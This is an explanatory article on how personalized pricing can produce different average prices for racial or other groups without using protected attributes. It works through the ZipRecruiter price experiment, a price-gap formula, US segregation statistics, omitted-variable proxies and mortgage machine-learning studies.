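# How personalized pricing produces unequal prices across groups without using race or other protected attributes

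## How a seller turns data about a customer into a price

In 2015 the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, charged from $6,600 to $8,400 for the same online tutoring package, depending on the customer's zip code. Larson, Mattu and Angwin found in *Unintended Consequences of Geographic Targeting* that Asians were 1.8 times as likely as non-Asians to live where the company quoted one of the higher prices.

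In personalized pricing, a seller charges customers different prices, or gives them different discounts, based on data about them, including where they live. Economists classify this as price discrimination, which means charging buyers different prices for reasons other than cost. The term does not imply lawbreaking, and it also applies to a cinema that sells cheaper tickets to students. Anti-discrimination laws cover certain characteristics, called protected attributes, such as race and sex. Income is usually not one of them.

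The seller tries to estimate willingness to pay, the most a customer would pay that seller for the product. This differs from what the customer can afford. Geoghegan, McBrien and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices*, a guide from two US advocacy groups, note that need and desperation also raise willingness to pay. So does a lack of alternatives. A rich customer with four competing shops nearby may refuse to pay much at any of them, while a poor customer with only one shop in reach may have to pay what it charges. A seller therefore needs some market power to personalize prices, or a competitor would undercut the high ones. It also needs customers who cannot easily resell to each other.

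### Collecting data and testing prices

The seller first gathers data about customers, then varies the price to see who buys, fits a statistical model to the results, and picks the most profitable price for each kind of customer. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, followed all of these steps with ZipRecruiter, an online recruiting service that charges employers a monthly subscription. To their knowledge, nobody had previously documented both that the method worked at scale and how it affected customers. ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, so the study has no racial groups to compare, but a shop selling to the public could follow the same steps.

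A covariate is any piece of data about a customer that the pricing model uses as an input. ZipRecruiter took its covariates from its registration form, on which employers give details including the job's location, their type of company, how many positions they want to fill and whether they offer medical benefits. Dubé and Misra turned twelve such answers into 133 yes-or-no variables.

Staff of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, reviewed documents from six companies that supply pricing and customer-profiling tools or advice. They reported in January 2025 that such tools can collect a shopper's location, device and language settings, past purchases, items left in a cart, and even how far down a page the shopper scrolls. A retailer can infer further facts from these data. For instance, someone who sorts products from cheapest to most expensive is probably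 short of money or careful with it. *The Price is Right* (Spivack, 2026), a report for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, also lists outside suppliers of data, including data brokers, banks and social media.

A seller has to vary its prices to learn how customers respond to them, because data about customers' characteristics alone doesn't reveal this. Between late August and late September 2015, ZipRecruiter showed each of the 7,867 employers who reached its payment page one of ten monthly prices, picked at random. The usual price was $99. The table below shows the results for seven of the ten prices. The last column is the price multiplied by the share of employers who subscribed.

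| Monthly price | Share who subscribed | Revenue per employer quoted |
|---|---|---|
| $19 | 36% | $6.84 |
| $59 | 27% | $15.93 |
| $99 | 24% | $23.76 |
| $199 | 18% | $35.82 |
| $249 | 17% | $42.33 |
| $299 | 13% | $38.87 |
| $399 | 11% | $43.89 |

Quadrupling the price from $99 to $399 cut sales by only a little more than half, so ZipRecruiter had been charging far less than it could. Random assignment matters because a seller that raises its prices in busy months might find, looking only at its past sales, that it sold most when its prices were highest.

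ZipRecruiter learned only whether each employer in the test bought at the price it was offered. An employer that subscribed at $99 might have been willing to pay $400, and one that declined at $199 might have paid $190 or nothing. Because the seller never sees a customer's willingness to pay, it can only work with the share of similar customers who buy at each price. If 18% buy at $199, then about 18% are willing to pay at least that much. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, point out that this missing information also makes the practice hard to audit, because an outsider has no record of what customers would have paid to compare with what the seller charged.

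### Fitting the model and choosing the price

A demand model generalizes from those shares by estimating the chance that a customer with given covariates x buys at a given price p, written D(p | x). Dubé and Misra used a standard form, the logit, in which the chance of a sale falls along an S-shaped curve as the price rises. Two numbers determine the curve for each employer: how attractive the service is before considering price, and how fast that attraction drops with each extra dollar. Both numbers depend on the 133 variables, so there are 266 effects to estimate from fewer than 8,000 yes-or-no answers. A model that large tends to fit random noise in the sample, so Dubé and Misra used the lasso, which penalizes large effects and sets many of them to exactly zero. They also re-estimated the model 100 times on reweighted data to see how much the results depended on which employers happened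 to turn up that month.

What remains is arithmetic. The expected revenue from a customer is the price times the chance that the customer buys at that price. For each set of covariates x, the seller chooses the price that makes this product as large as possible:

p\*(x) = the price p that maximizes p × D(p | x)

Suppose that among customers who look alike to the seller, the share who buy at price p is 1 − p/200, and that an extra sale costs the seller nothing. At $40, 80% buy and the seller takes in $32 per customer. At $160, 20% buy, which also brings in $32 per customer. Revenue per customer, p − p²/200, peaks at $100, where half of the customers buy and the seller takes in $50 per customer. When demand falls in a straight line like this and extra sales cost nothing, the best price is half the cut-off price, the lowest price at which nobody buys (here $200). If each sale does cost something,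 the most profitable price is higher. With a cost of $40 per sale, it would be $120.

Dubé and Misra calculated that ZipRecruiter's best single price for everyone was $327, which would bring in $39.01 per employer, compared with $25.09 at the old price of $99. Personalized prices would bring in $46.57, or 19% more than the best single price. These prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, with a median of $277, so most employers would have paid less than $327, while those willing to pay the most would have paid much more. The upper end of that range is somewhat doubtful because the experiment included no price above $399. ZipRecruiter's managers said they were unlikely to charge more than $499, and capping prices there would reduce the gain over a single price to 8%. A second experiment on new employers confirmed the predicted gains in profit. ZipRecruiter raised its standard price to $249 soon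 after the first experiment.

### Leaving the protected attribute out

If race is not among the covariates x, the formula above gives group-blind pricing, in which the seller uses x but not the protected attribute. Kallus and Zhou write the alternative, group-aware pricing, as p\*(x, a), where a is the customer's group. A seller might want group-aware pricing to earn more or to correct a difference between groups.

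The most important difference in what follows is the price gap, the average price a seller offers to one group minus the average price it offers to another. Price parity means the gap is zero, while access parity means the same share of each group buys the product. A seller can easily satisfy one and fail the other. For example, if one group has a cut-off price of $200, another has a cut-off price of $120, and the seller charges everybody $80, the price gap is zero, but 60% of the first group buys and only a third of the second does.

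Group-blind pricing does not guarantee either kind of parity, as Spivack warns retailers. One reason is that a covariate can act as a proxy, meaning that it predicts willingness to pay partly because it reveals the customer's group. US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a protected attribute, from disparate impact, which is applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another.

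### Degrees of price discrimination

Economists traditionally sort price discrimination into three degrees. In the first degree, the seller charges each customer the most that customer is willing to pay. In the second, the seller offers everyone the same terms, but the price depends on how much a customer buys, as with bulk discounts. In the third, the seller charges different prices to different groups, as with discounts for students or pensioners.

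Dubé and Misra give the example of six customers who are willing to pay $1, $2 and so on up to $6 for something that costs almost nothing to supply. With a single price, the seller does best at $4, where three customers buy and it earns $12. With first-degree discrimination, it charges each customer the most they are willing to pay and earns $21. If the seller's data instead let it separate the $1 customer from the $2 and $3 customers, and those from the remaining three, its best prices are $1, $2 and $4. All six customers then buy, and the seller earns $17. The customers together come out $4 ahead, compared with $3 under the single price. Other ways of dividing up the six would leave them worse off, so in theory more data can either help or harm customers as a whole. In the ZipRecruiter case, customers as a whole lost from personalization even though most of them would have paid less.

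Pricing by covariates is third-degree price discrimination with very small groups. Thirty yes-or-no covariates define more than a billion possible kinds of customer, and as the groups shrink, the prices move toward first-degree discrimination. They don't reach it, because two customers with the same covariates receive the same price, however much they differ in ways the seller cannot see. ZipRecruiter's data left out many of the differences between employers. When Dubé and Misra tested their model on employers they had held back from the estimation, it correctly predicted whether an employer would subscribe 77% of the time. Guessing "no" every time would have scored about as well, because roughly three-quarters of employers declined across the ten prices. The model was useful for estimating how quickly demand falls as the price rises, which is an input to the pricing formula, but much less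 useful for identifying individual buyers.

### Pricing by cost and pricing by the moment

All of this is value-based pricing, in which the seller sets the price according to what the customer will pay. Risk-based pricing instead depends on what the seller expects the customer to cost. Lenders charge more to borrowers who seem likely to default, and insurers charge more for flood cover in a hurricane zone. The statistical methods are similar, and a single price can combine both approaches. *Testimony of Lee A. Hepner* (2026), given to a US Senate subcommittee, describes a 2015 lawsuit that accused Farmers Insurance of raising premiums for customers it judged less sensitive to price, a trait unrelated to their risk. The parties settled before any court ruled on the merits.

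Personalized pricing also differs from dynamic pricing, which follows supply and demand. Air fares climb as the flight approaches and ride-hailing apps charge more at busy times, but if the pricing is purely dynamic, everyone who looks at the same moment sees the same price. *Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "algorithmic pricing" for any price-setting automated by a program, including both practices. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside. A ride-hailing app needs the rider's location to set a fare, and it may use the location only to gauge how many drivers and riders are nearby, or also to guess what this rider would pay.

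### How common the practice is

Nobody has a reliable count of how many sellers personalize prices. In 2022, Dubé and Misra called the extent of the practice unknown. In August 2026, Hepner, a lawyer at an advocacy group that campaigns against corporate power, told senators that it had become "near-ubiquitous" in consumer retail. The published evidence does not establish this, and it covers what sellers are able to do much better than what they actually charge.

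The six companies whose documents the FTC staff reviewed had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothing retailers and hardware stores. Several of the companies said their tools raise revenue, commonly by 2–5%. Geoghegan and colleagues cite the 250 clients as evidence that the practice is common, but not all of those clients necessarily personalize prices. Some of the tools set prices for whole groups of stores, others reorder search results, and some of the companies objected to the suggestion that their products set individual prices. Many of the staff's most striking examples, such as a site that shows new parents more expensive baby thermometers, were hypothetical. The staff wrote that they were still studying the effects on prices, and commissioner Andrew Ferguson dissented from publishing before that work was finished. The agency's new leadership cancelled a planned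 public comment period in 2025, which Spivack takes as a probable sign that the study is over.

Spivack finds that personalization most often takes the form of targeted discounts and loyalty programs, such as a coupon after a first visit or an offer to a customer who has not bought for a while. He treats charging each customer their estimated maximum price as something retailers could do, not something they are known to do. He developed his recommendations in consultation with companies, so readers may want to allow for possible industry influence. Targeted discounts can also produce unequal prices. The FTC staff give the example of a pharmacy that leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they would probably buy anyway. Those customers pay more than occasional shoppers, even though the pharmacy has not raised any prices.

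In a small survey by Spann and colleagues, 67.6% of the 71 pricing managers worked for firms that used pricing algorithms for at least some products. Just over half of those firms used data on customers' past behavior in their algorithms. Most respondents worked for large companies that did little of their business online. Firms without algorithms were more likely to tailor prices to individual customers, perhaps because most of them sold to other businesses.

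Geoghegan and colleagues tried to collect every publicly reported case of a seller personalizing prices and found eleven, one of which consists of complaints on sites such as Reddit. The best-supported case is the Washington Post, which told readers, as a New York law required, that it used their personal data to set their subscription prices. Other cases are only suspected. Researchers have found Uber and Lyft quoting different fares for the same trip at the same moment, which the companies attribute to market conditions. Delta Air Lines has denied that it will use AI to set individual prices. Instacart, a grocery delivery service, did show different customers different prices, but Albrecht, in *Instacart's price discrimination isn't price discrimination*, argues that these were random tests, like the one at ZipRecruiter, and weren't based on personal profiles.

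Lawmakers have started to act on what they call surveillance pricing without waiting for better data. The New York City Council moved to ban it in November 2026, according to Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026). The FTC says it lacks the power to ban the practice but will pursue companies that fail to disclose it, according to TechSpot's *The FTC is cracking down on companies* (2026).

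## How one pricing rule gives groups different average prices

A seller can charge next-door neighbors from different groups the same price and still charge one group more on average. This happens when the groups tend to live in different places or differ in other characteristics the seller uses to set prices. Group membership itself need not affect what a customer will pay.

Suppose a seller knows only which of two zip codes each customer lives in. As before, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and an extra sale costs nothing, so the most profitable price in each zip code is half the cut-off price. The cut-off price is $200 in zip 1 and $120 in zip 2, so the seller charges $100 in zip 1 and $60 in zip 2. The customers belong to two groups, A and B. Within each zip code, both groups have the same demand, so knowing a customer's group would not change the most profitable price.

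| | Zip 1 (price $100) | Zip 2 (price $60) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (2,000 customers) | 1,600 (80%) | 400 (20%) | $92 |
| Group B (3,000 customers) | 900 (30%) | 2,100 (70%) | $72 |

Group A averages 0.8 × $100 + 0.2 × $60 = $92, and group B averages 0.3 × $100 + 0.7 × $60 = $72. The price gap is $20, even though nobody pays more than a neighbor from the other group. Access parity also holds, because half of the customers in each zip code buy at the local price, so half of each group buys.

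### The price gap formula

Let P(x | a) be the share of group a's customers who have covariates x. The group's average price is then the sum, over all values of x, of the price p\*(x) times that share. Subtracting group b's average from group a's gives the price gap:

price gap = Σₓ p\*(x) × [P(x | a) − P(x | b)]

In the example this is $100 × (0.8 − 0.3) + $60 × (0.2 − 0.7), or $50 − $30 = $20.

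Each group's shares add up to 100%, so the differences in square brackets add up to zero. If the seller charges one price everywhere, that price multiplies a total of zero and there is no gap. There is also no gap, however much prices vary, if both groups have the same mix of covariates, because then every bracket is zero. For instance, if 80% of group B lived in zip 1, group B would average $92 too. With only two zip codes, the gap is the difference in price times the difference in shares, here $40 × 0.5.

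A gap therefore needs prices that vary with x and groups with different mixes of x. With three or more zip codes, the groups' average prices can be equal even when both conditions hold, because the terms can cancel out. For example, if prices in three zip codes are $60, $80 and $100, all of group B lives in the $80 zip code, and group A is split evenly between the other two, both groups average $80. This example would fail a stricter kind of price parity that Kallus and Zhou also define, which requires both groups to face the same distribution of prices and not only the same average.

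The formula holds for any covariate. If a shop sends coupons to people who leave items in their online carts, and one group does this more often, that group will pay less on average.

### Equal treatment and equal averages

Kallus and Zhou use the term "x-conditional price parity" for the rule that customers with the same covariates x get the same price whatever their group, or p(x, a) = p(x, b) for groups a and b. They note that this rule generally doesn't equalize the groups' average prices, because the groups' covariates differ. Group-blind pricing satisfies the rule, since a formula that leaves out the group cannot give different prices to two customers with the same x. A seller that leaves race out of its model can therefore truthfully say that it treats like customers alike, even if its average prices differ by race.

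Equal averages don't guarantee equal treatment either. Suppose the seller in the example kept its prices for group A and charged everyone in group B $92. Both groups would then average $92, but members of group B in zip 2 would pay $32 more than their neighbors in group A.

The zip code in the example helps predict a customer's group, since group A makes up 64% of the customers in zip 1 and 16% of those in zip 2. It is not a proxy, however, because once the seller knows the zip code, knowing the group would not improve its estimate of willingness to pay. A seller could therefore remove every proxy from its model and still have a price gap. Research on insurance, where the law often bars insurers from using protected attributes, also distinguishes proxy discrimination from unfairness between groups. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) presents a statistical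 model free of proxy discrimination in which the natural price still fails all three of the most popular tests of fairness between groups. *Fair Pricing in Long-Term Insurance* (2026) notes that prices can be free of proxy discrimination without being fair between groups, and vice versa.

### Where different groups live in the United States

Researchers usually measure residential segregation with the index of dissimilarity, the percentage of one group that would have to move for both groups to have the same distribution across neighborhoods. The index in the example is 50, because 1,000 of group A's 2,000 customers would have to move from zip 1 to zip 2 to match group B's 30–70 split.

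The index also limits the price gap. The index is half the sum of the absolute values of the bracketed differences in the formula, expressed as a percentage. For a given index, the gap is largest when one group is over-represented only where the price is highest and the other only where it is lowest. The gap therefore cannot exceed the difference between the highest and lowest prices times the index divided by 100. The example reaches this limit, at $40 × 0.5 = $20.

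Real American cities are about as segregated as the example. In *Metropolitan Segregation*, Logan and Stults (2021) used the 2020 Census to calculate average indexes for US metropolitan areas, measured against white residents, of 55 for Black residents, 45.5 for Hispanic residents and about 40 for Asian residents. In an area with an index of 55, local prices that differ by at most $40 could produce a gap of up to $22 between the two groups' average prices. The Black-white index has fallen from 77 in 1980, while the other two have changed little. It also varies widely between areas. Newark, New Jersey, had an index of 76.6, while metropolitan areas where fewer than 5% of residents are Black averaged 34. The typical white resident of a metropolitan area lived in a neighborhood that was 69% white and 9% Black, and the typical Black resident lived in one that was 34% white and 41% Black.

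In newer figures from America's Health Rankings, a yearly state-by-state report, the Black-white index for 2020–2024 ranges from 46 in Delaware to 80 in Montana. Montana has very few Black residents, though, and the index tends to be high for small groups.

Both sets of figures use census tracts, which typically have about 4,000 residents. Zip codes are usually larger, and larger areas tend to give a lower index because they average out differences within them. But *The changing spatial pattern of metropolitan racial segregation, 1900–2020* (2026) found that segregation between larger areas, such as a city and its suburbs, made up nearly half of the Black-white total in 2020. A seller that sets one price per town could still produce a considerable gap.

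The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US research organization, ranks zip codes on seven indicators, including poverty and employment, and sorts them into five tiers. According to EIG's *Distressed Communities Index* (2025), Black and Hispanic people are a third of the US population but more than half of the residents of "distressed" zip codes, the lowest tier. EIG's *Key Findings*, which uses slightly older data, reports that the share of Black Americans living in distressed zip codes is almost three times the share among non-Hispanic whites. The average poverty rate in these zip codes is more than four times that in the top tier. These figures are more directly relevant to pricing than the dissimilarity index, because a price gap arises only if the places where a group is concentrated also have unusually high or low prices. Local poverty could plausibly raise or lower prices.

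The formula works the same way for income groups. For 40 years, Americans have increasingly lived near people with similar incomes, according to research described by McKay (2025) in *American neighborhoods are segregated by income*. A New York Times analysis quoted by FlowingData (2022) found that half of families in metropolitan areas lived in neighborhoods with incomes within 25% of the regional median, down from 62% a generation earlier. In Greater Boston, Boston Indicators (2025) found that 15% of high-income families lived in mostly high-income areas in 2023, and that such clustering had more than doubled since 1980.

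Differences in income don't fully explain where racial groups live. Brown University (2021), reporting on Logan's work, said that most people of color live in neighborhoods with more crime and lower-performing schools than their white peers do, whatever their household income. If prices vary by neighborhood, a price gap between racial groups could therefore remain even among people with equal incomes.

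These figures describe residents, but the formula depends on where a seller's customers live. If only well-off families of every race shop for a product, its customers may be less segregated than the population. An auditor who used census data instead of customer records could therefore overstate or understate the gap.

### Whether such a gap is unfair

One view is that the $20 gap in the example is not unfair. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (2017) starts from the idea that any claim of discrimination rests on comparing two groups that differ only in the protected attribute. In the example, those groups are A and B customers in the same zip code, who pay the same price.

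A study of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s supports this way of comparing. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) re-examined the figures, in which women made up 32% of admitted applicants and 46% of rejected ones. The apparent bias against women disappeared within individual departments. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) uses the case to argue that requiring equal overall rates can be too strong. By the same reasoning, group A pays more only because more of its members live where everyone pays more.

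But zip codes may not be comparable to departments. Berkeley's applicants chose where to apply, while income and a history of segregation limit where people can live. A department with few places also has to turn applicants away, whereas a seller chooses to charge zip 1 more than zip 2 because that is more profitable.

The result of such a test also depends on which differences between customers count as legitimate. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) warns that a decision-maker can use this choice to game the system, and recommends leaving it to legal or subject experts. If a seller may treat every covariate in its model as legitimate, group-blind pricing will always pass the test.

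Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, study a much stricter standard, under which customers who cost the same to serve must face the same distribution of prices in both groups, even if one group is willing to pay more. The seller in the example would violate it, because every sale costs the seller the same, yet 80% of group A and only 30% of group B face the $100 price. Strack and Yang argue that banning the use of protected attributes may have little effect when sellers have so much other data. They cite US fair-lending law as an example of the stricter standard.

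The two sides mainly disagree about whether a higher willingness to pay is a good enough reason to charge someone more. Someone who thinks it is will see the gap as a side effect of where people live, while someone who thinks only differences in cost justify different prices will think group A pays an average of $20 extra for no good reason. In lending and insurance, where customers' costs differ, Kallus and Zhou favor equal prices for customers with the same covariates. For consumer goods, they favor equal average prices across groups.

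Many people consider price discrimination unfair, but *The Ethics of Price Discrimination* (2015) notes that economists argue it often leaves people better off overall than a single price would. In the example, charging everyone $75, the most profitable single price, would close the gap in average prices, but the share of group B that buys would fall from 50% to 45%, while group A's share would rise to 57.5%. The unequal prices therefore benefit the poorer group if that is group B, but they put the heavier burden on the people least able to bear it if group A is poorer.

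Customers may never notice such a gap. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) assumes that people feel unfairly treated when they pay more than their social contacts do on average, and it measures the gap between groups separately. If most of a customer's friends live in the same zip code, most of them will report the same price. To find the gap, someone has to compare prices across zip codes and match them with data on who lives where, as Larson, Mattu and Angwin did for the Princeton Review.

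## How location and other data stand in for group membership

Knowing a customer's group would often help a seller, though it would not have in the zip-code example so far. Customers who look identical in the seller's data can still differ by group in what they will pay, because the data leave out things such as wealth or how many other shops a customer can reach. If the seller leaves group membership out of its model, part of this difference shows up as an effect of whichever variables correlate with the group.

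Suppose that demand depends on a customer's group but not on location. The cut-off price is $200 for group A and $120 for group B. Zip 1 has 800 A customers and 200 B customers, while zip 2 has 300 and 700. Demand again falls in a straight line as the price rises, and extra sales cost the seller nothing. A seller that knew each customer's group would charge A customers $100 and B customers $60 in both zip codes.

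A seller that knows only the zip code faces a mixture of the two groups' demand:

D(p | x) = Σₐ P(a | x) × D(p | x, a)

Here P(a | x) is the share of customers with covariates x who belong to group a, and D(p | x, a) is the chance that a member of that group with those covariates buys at price p. In zip 1, each $1 increase in price loses the seller 1/200 of the A customers and 1/120 of the B customers. Since 80% of customers there are in A and 20% are in B, the seller loses 0.57% of all customers per dollar. At that rate, sales would reach zero at a cut-off price of about $176, and the most profitable price is half that, about $88. In zip 2 the loss is 0.73% per dollar, so the cut-off price is about $136 and the most profitable price is $68. Only A customers buy above $120, and no price in that range would earn more in either zip.

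| | Price if the seller knew the group | Customers at $88 (zip 1) | Customers at $68 (zip 2) | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | $100 | 800 | 300 | $83 |
| Group B | $60 | 200 | 700 | $73 |

If the seller ignores group membership when setting prices, the price gap falls from $40 to $10. If it ignored zip codes too, it would charge everyone $77 and there would be no gap. The remaining $10 gap therefore comes from using zip codes, even though moving from one zip code to the other would not change what anyone is willing to pay.

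The effects on individuals are larger than the averages suggest. A group B customer in the mostly-A zip code pays $88 instead of $60, while a group A customer in zip 2 pays $68 instead of $100. The seller treats people partly as typical residents of their neighborhood, which raises prices for members of the lower-paying group who live among the higher-paying one. The zip-code prices also lead 59% of group A and 39% of group B to buy, compared with half of each group at group-aware prices.

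The seller cannot tell from its sales why zip 1 is more profitable. At any price up to $120, sales would be identical if location were all that mattered and everybody in zip 1 had a cut-off price of $176. The seller also has little reason to find out, because using zip codes raises its revenue from about $76,900 to $78,200 whatever the explanation.

### The omitted-variable formula

A linear model shows how the group's effect ends up in the coefficient on location. Suppose the most profitable price for a customer is

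p = α + βx + γg

where x is 1 in zip 1 and 0 in zip 2, and g is 1 for group A and 0 for group B. The coefficient β is the effect of location itself, and γ is the difference between the groups at the same location. If the seller fits this model without g, the coefficient on x becomes

β + γδ

where δ is the difference in group A's share between the two zip codes. In the example β is 0, γ is $40 and δ is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the coefficient is $20. That is the difference between $88 and $68. If living in zip 1 also raised the best price by $10 in its own right, the coefficient would be $30, of which $20 would come from the group.

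Statisticians call γδ omitted-variable bias. The word "bias" can mislead, because $20 is the right difference for a seller that knows only the zip code and is wrong only as a measure of the effect of location itself.

A covariate works as a proxy only if γ and δ are both nonzero. In the earlier example, where only location mattered, γ was zero.

A related formula gives the size of the price gap. Let R² be the share of the variation in group membership that the covariates explain. It is 0 if they reveal nothing about the group and 1 if they identify it exactly. When demand depends only on the group, the gap under group-blind pricing is approximately

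price gap ≈ γ × R²

In the example, R² is about 0.25, so the formula gives 0.25 × $40 = $10. The formula is exact if the price rises in proportion to group A's share among customers who look alike in the data, which is nearly true here.

The difference γ may come from something correlated with race or sex rather than from race or sex itself. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, distinguishes protected attributes that predict an outcome only because they correlate with something unobserved, such as wealth, from those more directly connected to the outcome, as age may be to future income. Economists use the term statistical discrimination for a firm's use of group membership to infer something it cannot observe. A group-blind seller can end up doing the same indirectly by using a zip code that reveals the group.

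If the missing information is income, a seller that learns each customer's income no longer needs clues about race. This removes the proxy but can widen the price gap between groups. Suppose everyone in group A is well off, everyone in group B is poor, and income fully explains the difference in their cut-off prices. A seller that prices by income would again charge group A $100 and group B $60. As in the earlier example, the $40 gap would come from the groups' different covariates.

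### How weak clues add up

Few covariates reveal much about a person's group on their own, but many of them together can. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a seller has a set of yes-or-no covariates, each of which is "yes" for 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Within each group, the covariates are unrelated to one another. The best guess is that anyone with more "yes" than "no" answers belongs to group A. The table shows how often this guess is right and how much of the group-aware price gap returns under the formula above.

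| Number of covariates | Correct guesses | Share of the gap that returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 4% |
| 25 | 85% | 56% |
| 101 | 98% | 94% |

If the group-aware gap is $40, a single covariate produces a gap of $1.60, while 101 covariates produce a gap of about $37.50. Someone who checked the covariates one at a time would find that each correlates only weakly with the group. In practice, covariates such as a customer's zip code and distance to the nearest competitor carry much of the same information, so accuracy rises more slowly than in the table. But sellers can have many covariates, and ZipRecruiter's model used 133.

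The seller fits the demand model to predict purchases. If demand differs between groups, any combination of covariates that separates the groups will also improve those predictions, even if the seller never tries to infer anyone's group.

Gillis measured how well ordinary loan files predict protected attributes, using mortgage applications that the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected. The files have more than 40 variables, mostly standard ones such as income, debts and the terms of the loan. Gillis removed each protected attribute in turn and predicted it from the remaining variables. A common measure of accuracy, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a random person who has the attribute than to a random person who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was 0.84 for whether applicants were older than the area's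 median age and 0.90 for their marital status.

Gillis compared how well two models predicted whether a borrower was Black, one using the loan file and the other using the Census Bureau's equivalent of the zip code. One model had an AUC of 0.86 and the other 0.79. The article gives the higher figure for location, but the two figures are probably swapped, because Gillis concludes that the loan file was the better predictor and describes its accuracy curve as higher almost throughout. Either way, both models predict race more accurately than the zip code predicts group membership in the example above, where the AUC is 0.75. Gillis expects lenders with newer kinds of data, such as purchase and payment histories, to predict race even more accurately.

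Banning zip codes because they reveal race would leave much of the information about race in use, since the loan file predicts race with an AUC of 0.79. If the loan file is a better predictor than zip codes, the ban would leave the more revealing data in use.

### Removing race from mortgage models

Much of the evidence on the effects of dropping race from a model comes from mortgages, partly because US lenders must collect and report data on applicants' race. This evidence therefore concerns risk-based pricing, not pricing by willingness to pay.

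In *Big Data and Discrimination*, Gillis and Spiess (2019) simulated a lender using the Boston data. They generated defaults from a statistical model and trained a random forest, an algorithm that combines many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants with about 50 variables each. They then used it to predict the default risk of 2,000 other applicants. Removing race from the model did little to change the differences in predicted risk between white, Black and Hispanic applicants. When they also removed the ten variables that correlated most with race, the differences shrank but persisted.

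The simulation shows that banning particular inputs may barely reduce a gap, whichever mechanism produces it. It can't show that the algorithm was inferring applicants' race, because Gillis and Spiess assumed that race had no direct effect on default (γ = 0 in the terms used above). An algorithm with the full data therefore had nothing to gain from inferring race. The groups' predicted risks differed mainly because the applicants' finances did, as in the example where only location mattered.

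Gillis later repeated the exercise with two groups, white applicants and minority applicants. Removing the ten variables again narrowed the gap between the groups' median risks but did not close it. The gap narrowed partly because an algorithm with fewer variables distinguishes less between people, so all of its predictions move closer together. Similarly, a seller that uses fewer variables will tend to have a smaller price gap simply because its prices vary less.

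Leaving out race can also widen the gap between groups' predicted defaults. In another of Gillis's simulations, ability is equally common in both groups and people with more ability default less, but the lender sees only whether applicants went to college. Colleges discriminate against minority students, so fewer of them attend. A model without race therefore predicts more defaults among minority loan applicants. A model with race can weight college attendance differently for each group, which brings its predictions for the two groups closer together. Gillis claims only that the effect of including race is hard to know in advance, not that it usually narrows the gap.

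### Inferring race or fitting the data better

When a company replaces a simple model with machine learning, its prices for different groups may move apart for two reasons. The new model may reconstruct an excluded attribute such as race from the other variables, which *Predictably Unequal* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) calls triangulation. The new model is also more flexible, so it can fit more complicated relationships between those variables and the outcome.

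Suppose default is common only among borrowers who have both a low income and a large debt. A simple model that adds separate effects of income and debt will spread this extra risk over everyone who has one or the other, while a more flexible model will assign it to the borrowers who have both. If more of these borrowers belong to one group, the flexible model widens the difference between the groups' interest rates, although race would add nothing to the prediction.

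Fuster and colleagues compared traditional and machine-learning predictions of default on US mortgages. In a summary on the economics website VoxEU, they report that the unequal effects came mainly from flexibility and less from triangulation. Machine learning made interest rates more unequal among borrowers who got a mortgage, but it helped disadvantaged groups get one. Kallus and Zhou interpret the study as showing that minority borrowers get greater access but bear a greater price burden.

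This result is stronger evidence about real lending than the simulation by Gillis and Spiess or the one by Gillis alone, because it is based on actual defaults. It also suggests that most of the increase in inequality would remain even if lenders stopped their models from inferring race.

The mixture formula also applies to pricing by willingness to pay, because it holds for any prediction that leaves out the group. *Algorithmic Pricing with Protected Consumer Characteristics*, which models a firm that targets groups with different willingness to pay, likewise notes that bias may persist under a ban on using protected attributes, because other data correlate with those attributes. The direction of the gap can differ, however. A lender may charge a borrower who seems poor more because they look risky, while a shop may give the same person a discount.

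The relative importance of triangulation may also differ between mortgages and retail, because it depends on both parts of γ × R². Mortgage files reveal a lot about race, so R² is high, but they also describe applicants' finances in detail, so γ may be small. A retailer that knows only a zip code and a browsing history has a lower R², but it also knows much less about its customers' incomes and alternatives, so γ may be much larger. Proxies could therefore account for more of the price gap in retail than in mortgages. Fuster and colleagues' finding doesn't settle this. Doing so would require a retailer's sales records matched to its customers' race.

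### Why correlation does not identify a proxy

Regulators and researchers have looked for a test to separate proxies from ordinary predictors, so that sellers could drop only the proxies. The simplest approach is to ban inputs that correlate strongly with a protected attribute. According to Gillis, the legal scholars Hurley and Adebayo drafted a model bill along these lines for credit scores. In 2019, the US housing department proposed letting lenders defend an algorithm by showing that none of its inputs were close proxies for protected attributes, but it left the provision out of the final rule.

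Correlation alone cannot identify proxies. The correlation between zip code and group was 0.49 in the earlier example, where only location mattered, and is 0.50 in this section's example, where only the group matters. Any reasonable threshold would ban the zip code in both cases or in neither, although it is a proxy in only one of them. A ban based on each variable's own correlation with the group would also miss the 101 weak clues. Since most of the variables that lenders use correlate with race to some extent, a strict threshold would leave them with little to base their predictions on.

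*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) defines a proxy more strictly, as a component of a model that correlates closely with the protected attribute and also influences the model's output. A component can combine several inputs, so this approach can detect inputs that are weak proxies individually but act as a strong one together. It also disregards inputs that correlate with race but don't affect the price. But it cannot distinguish between the two zip-code examples, because in both the zip code correlates with the group and affects the price.

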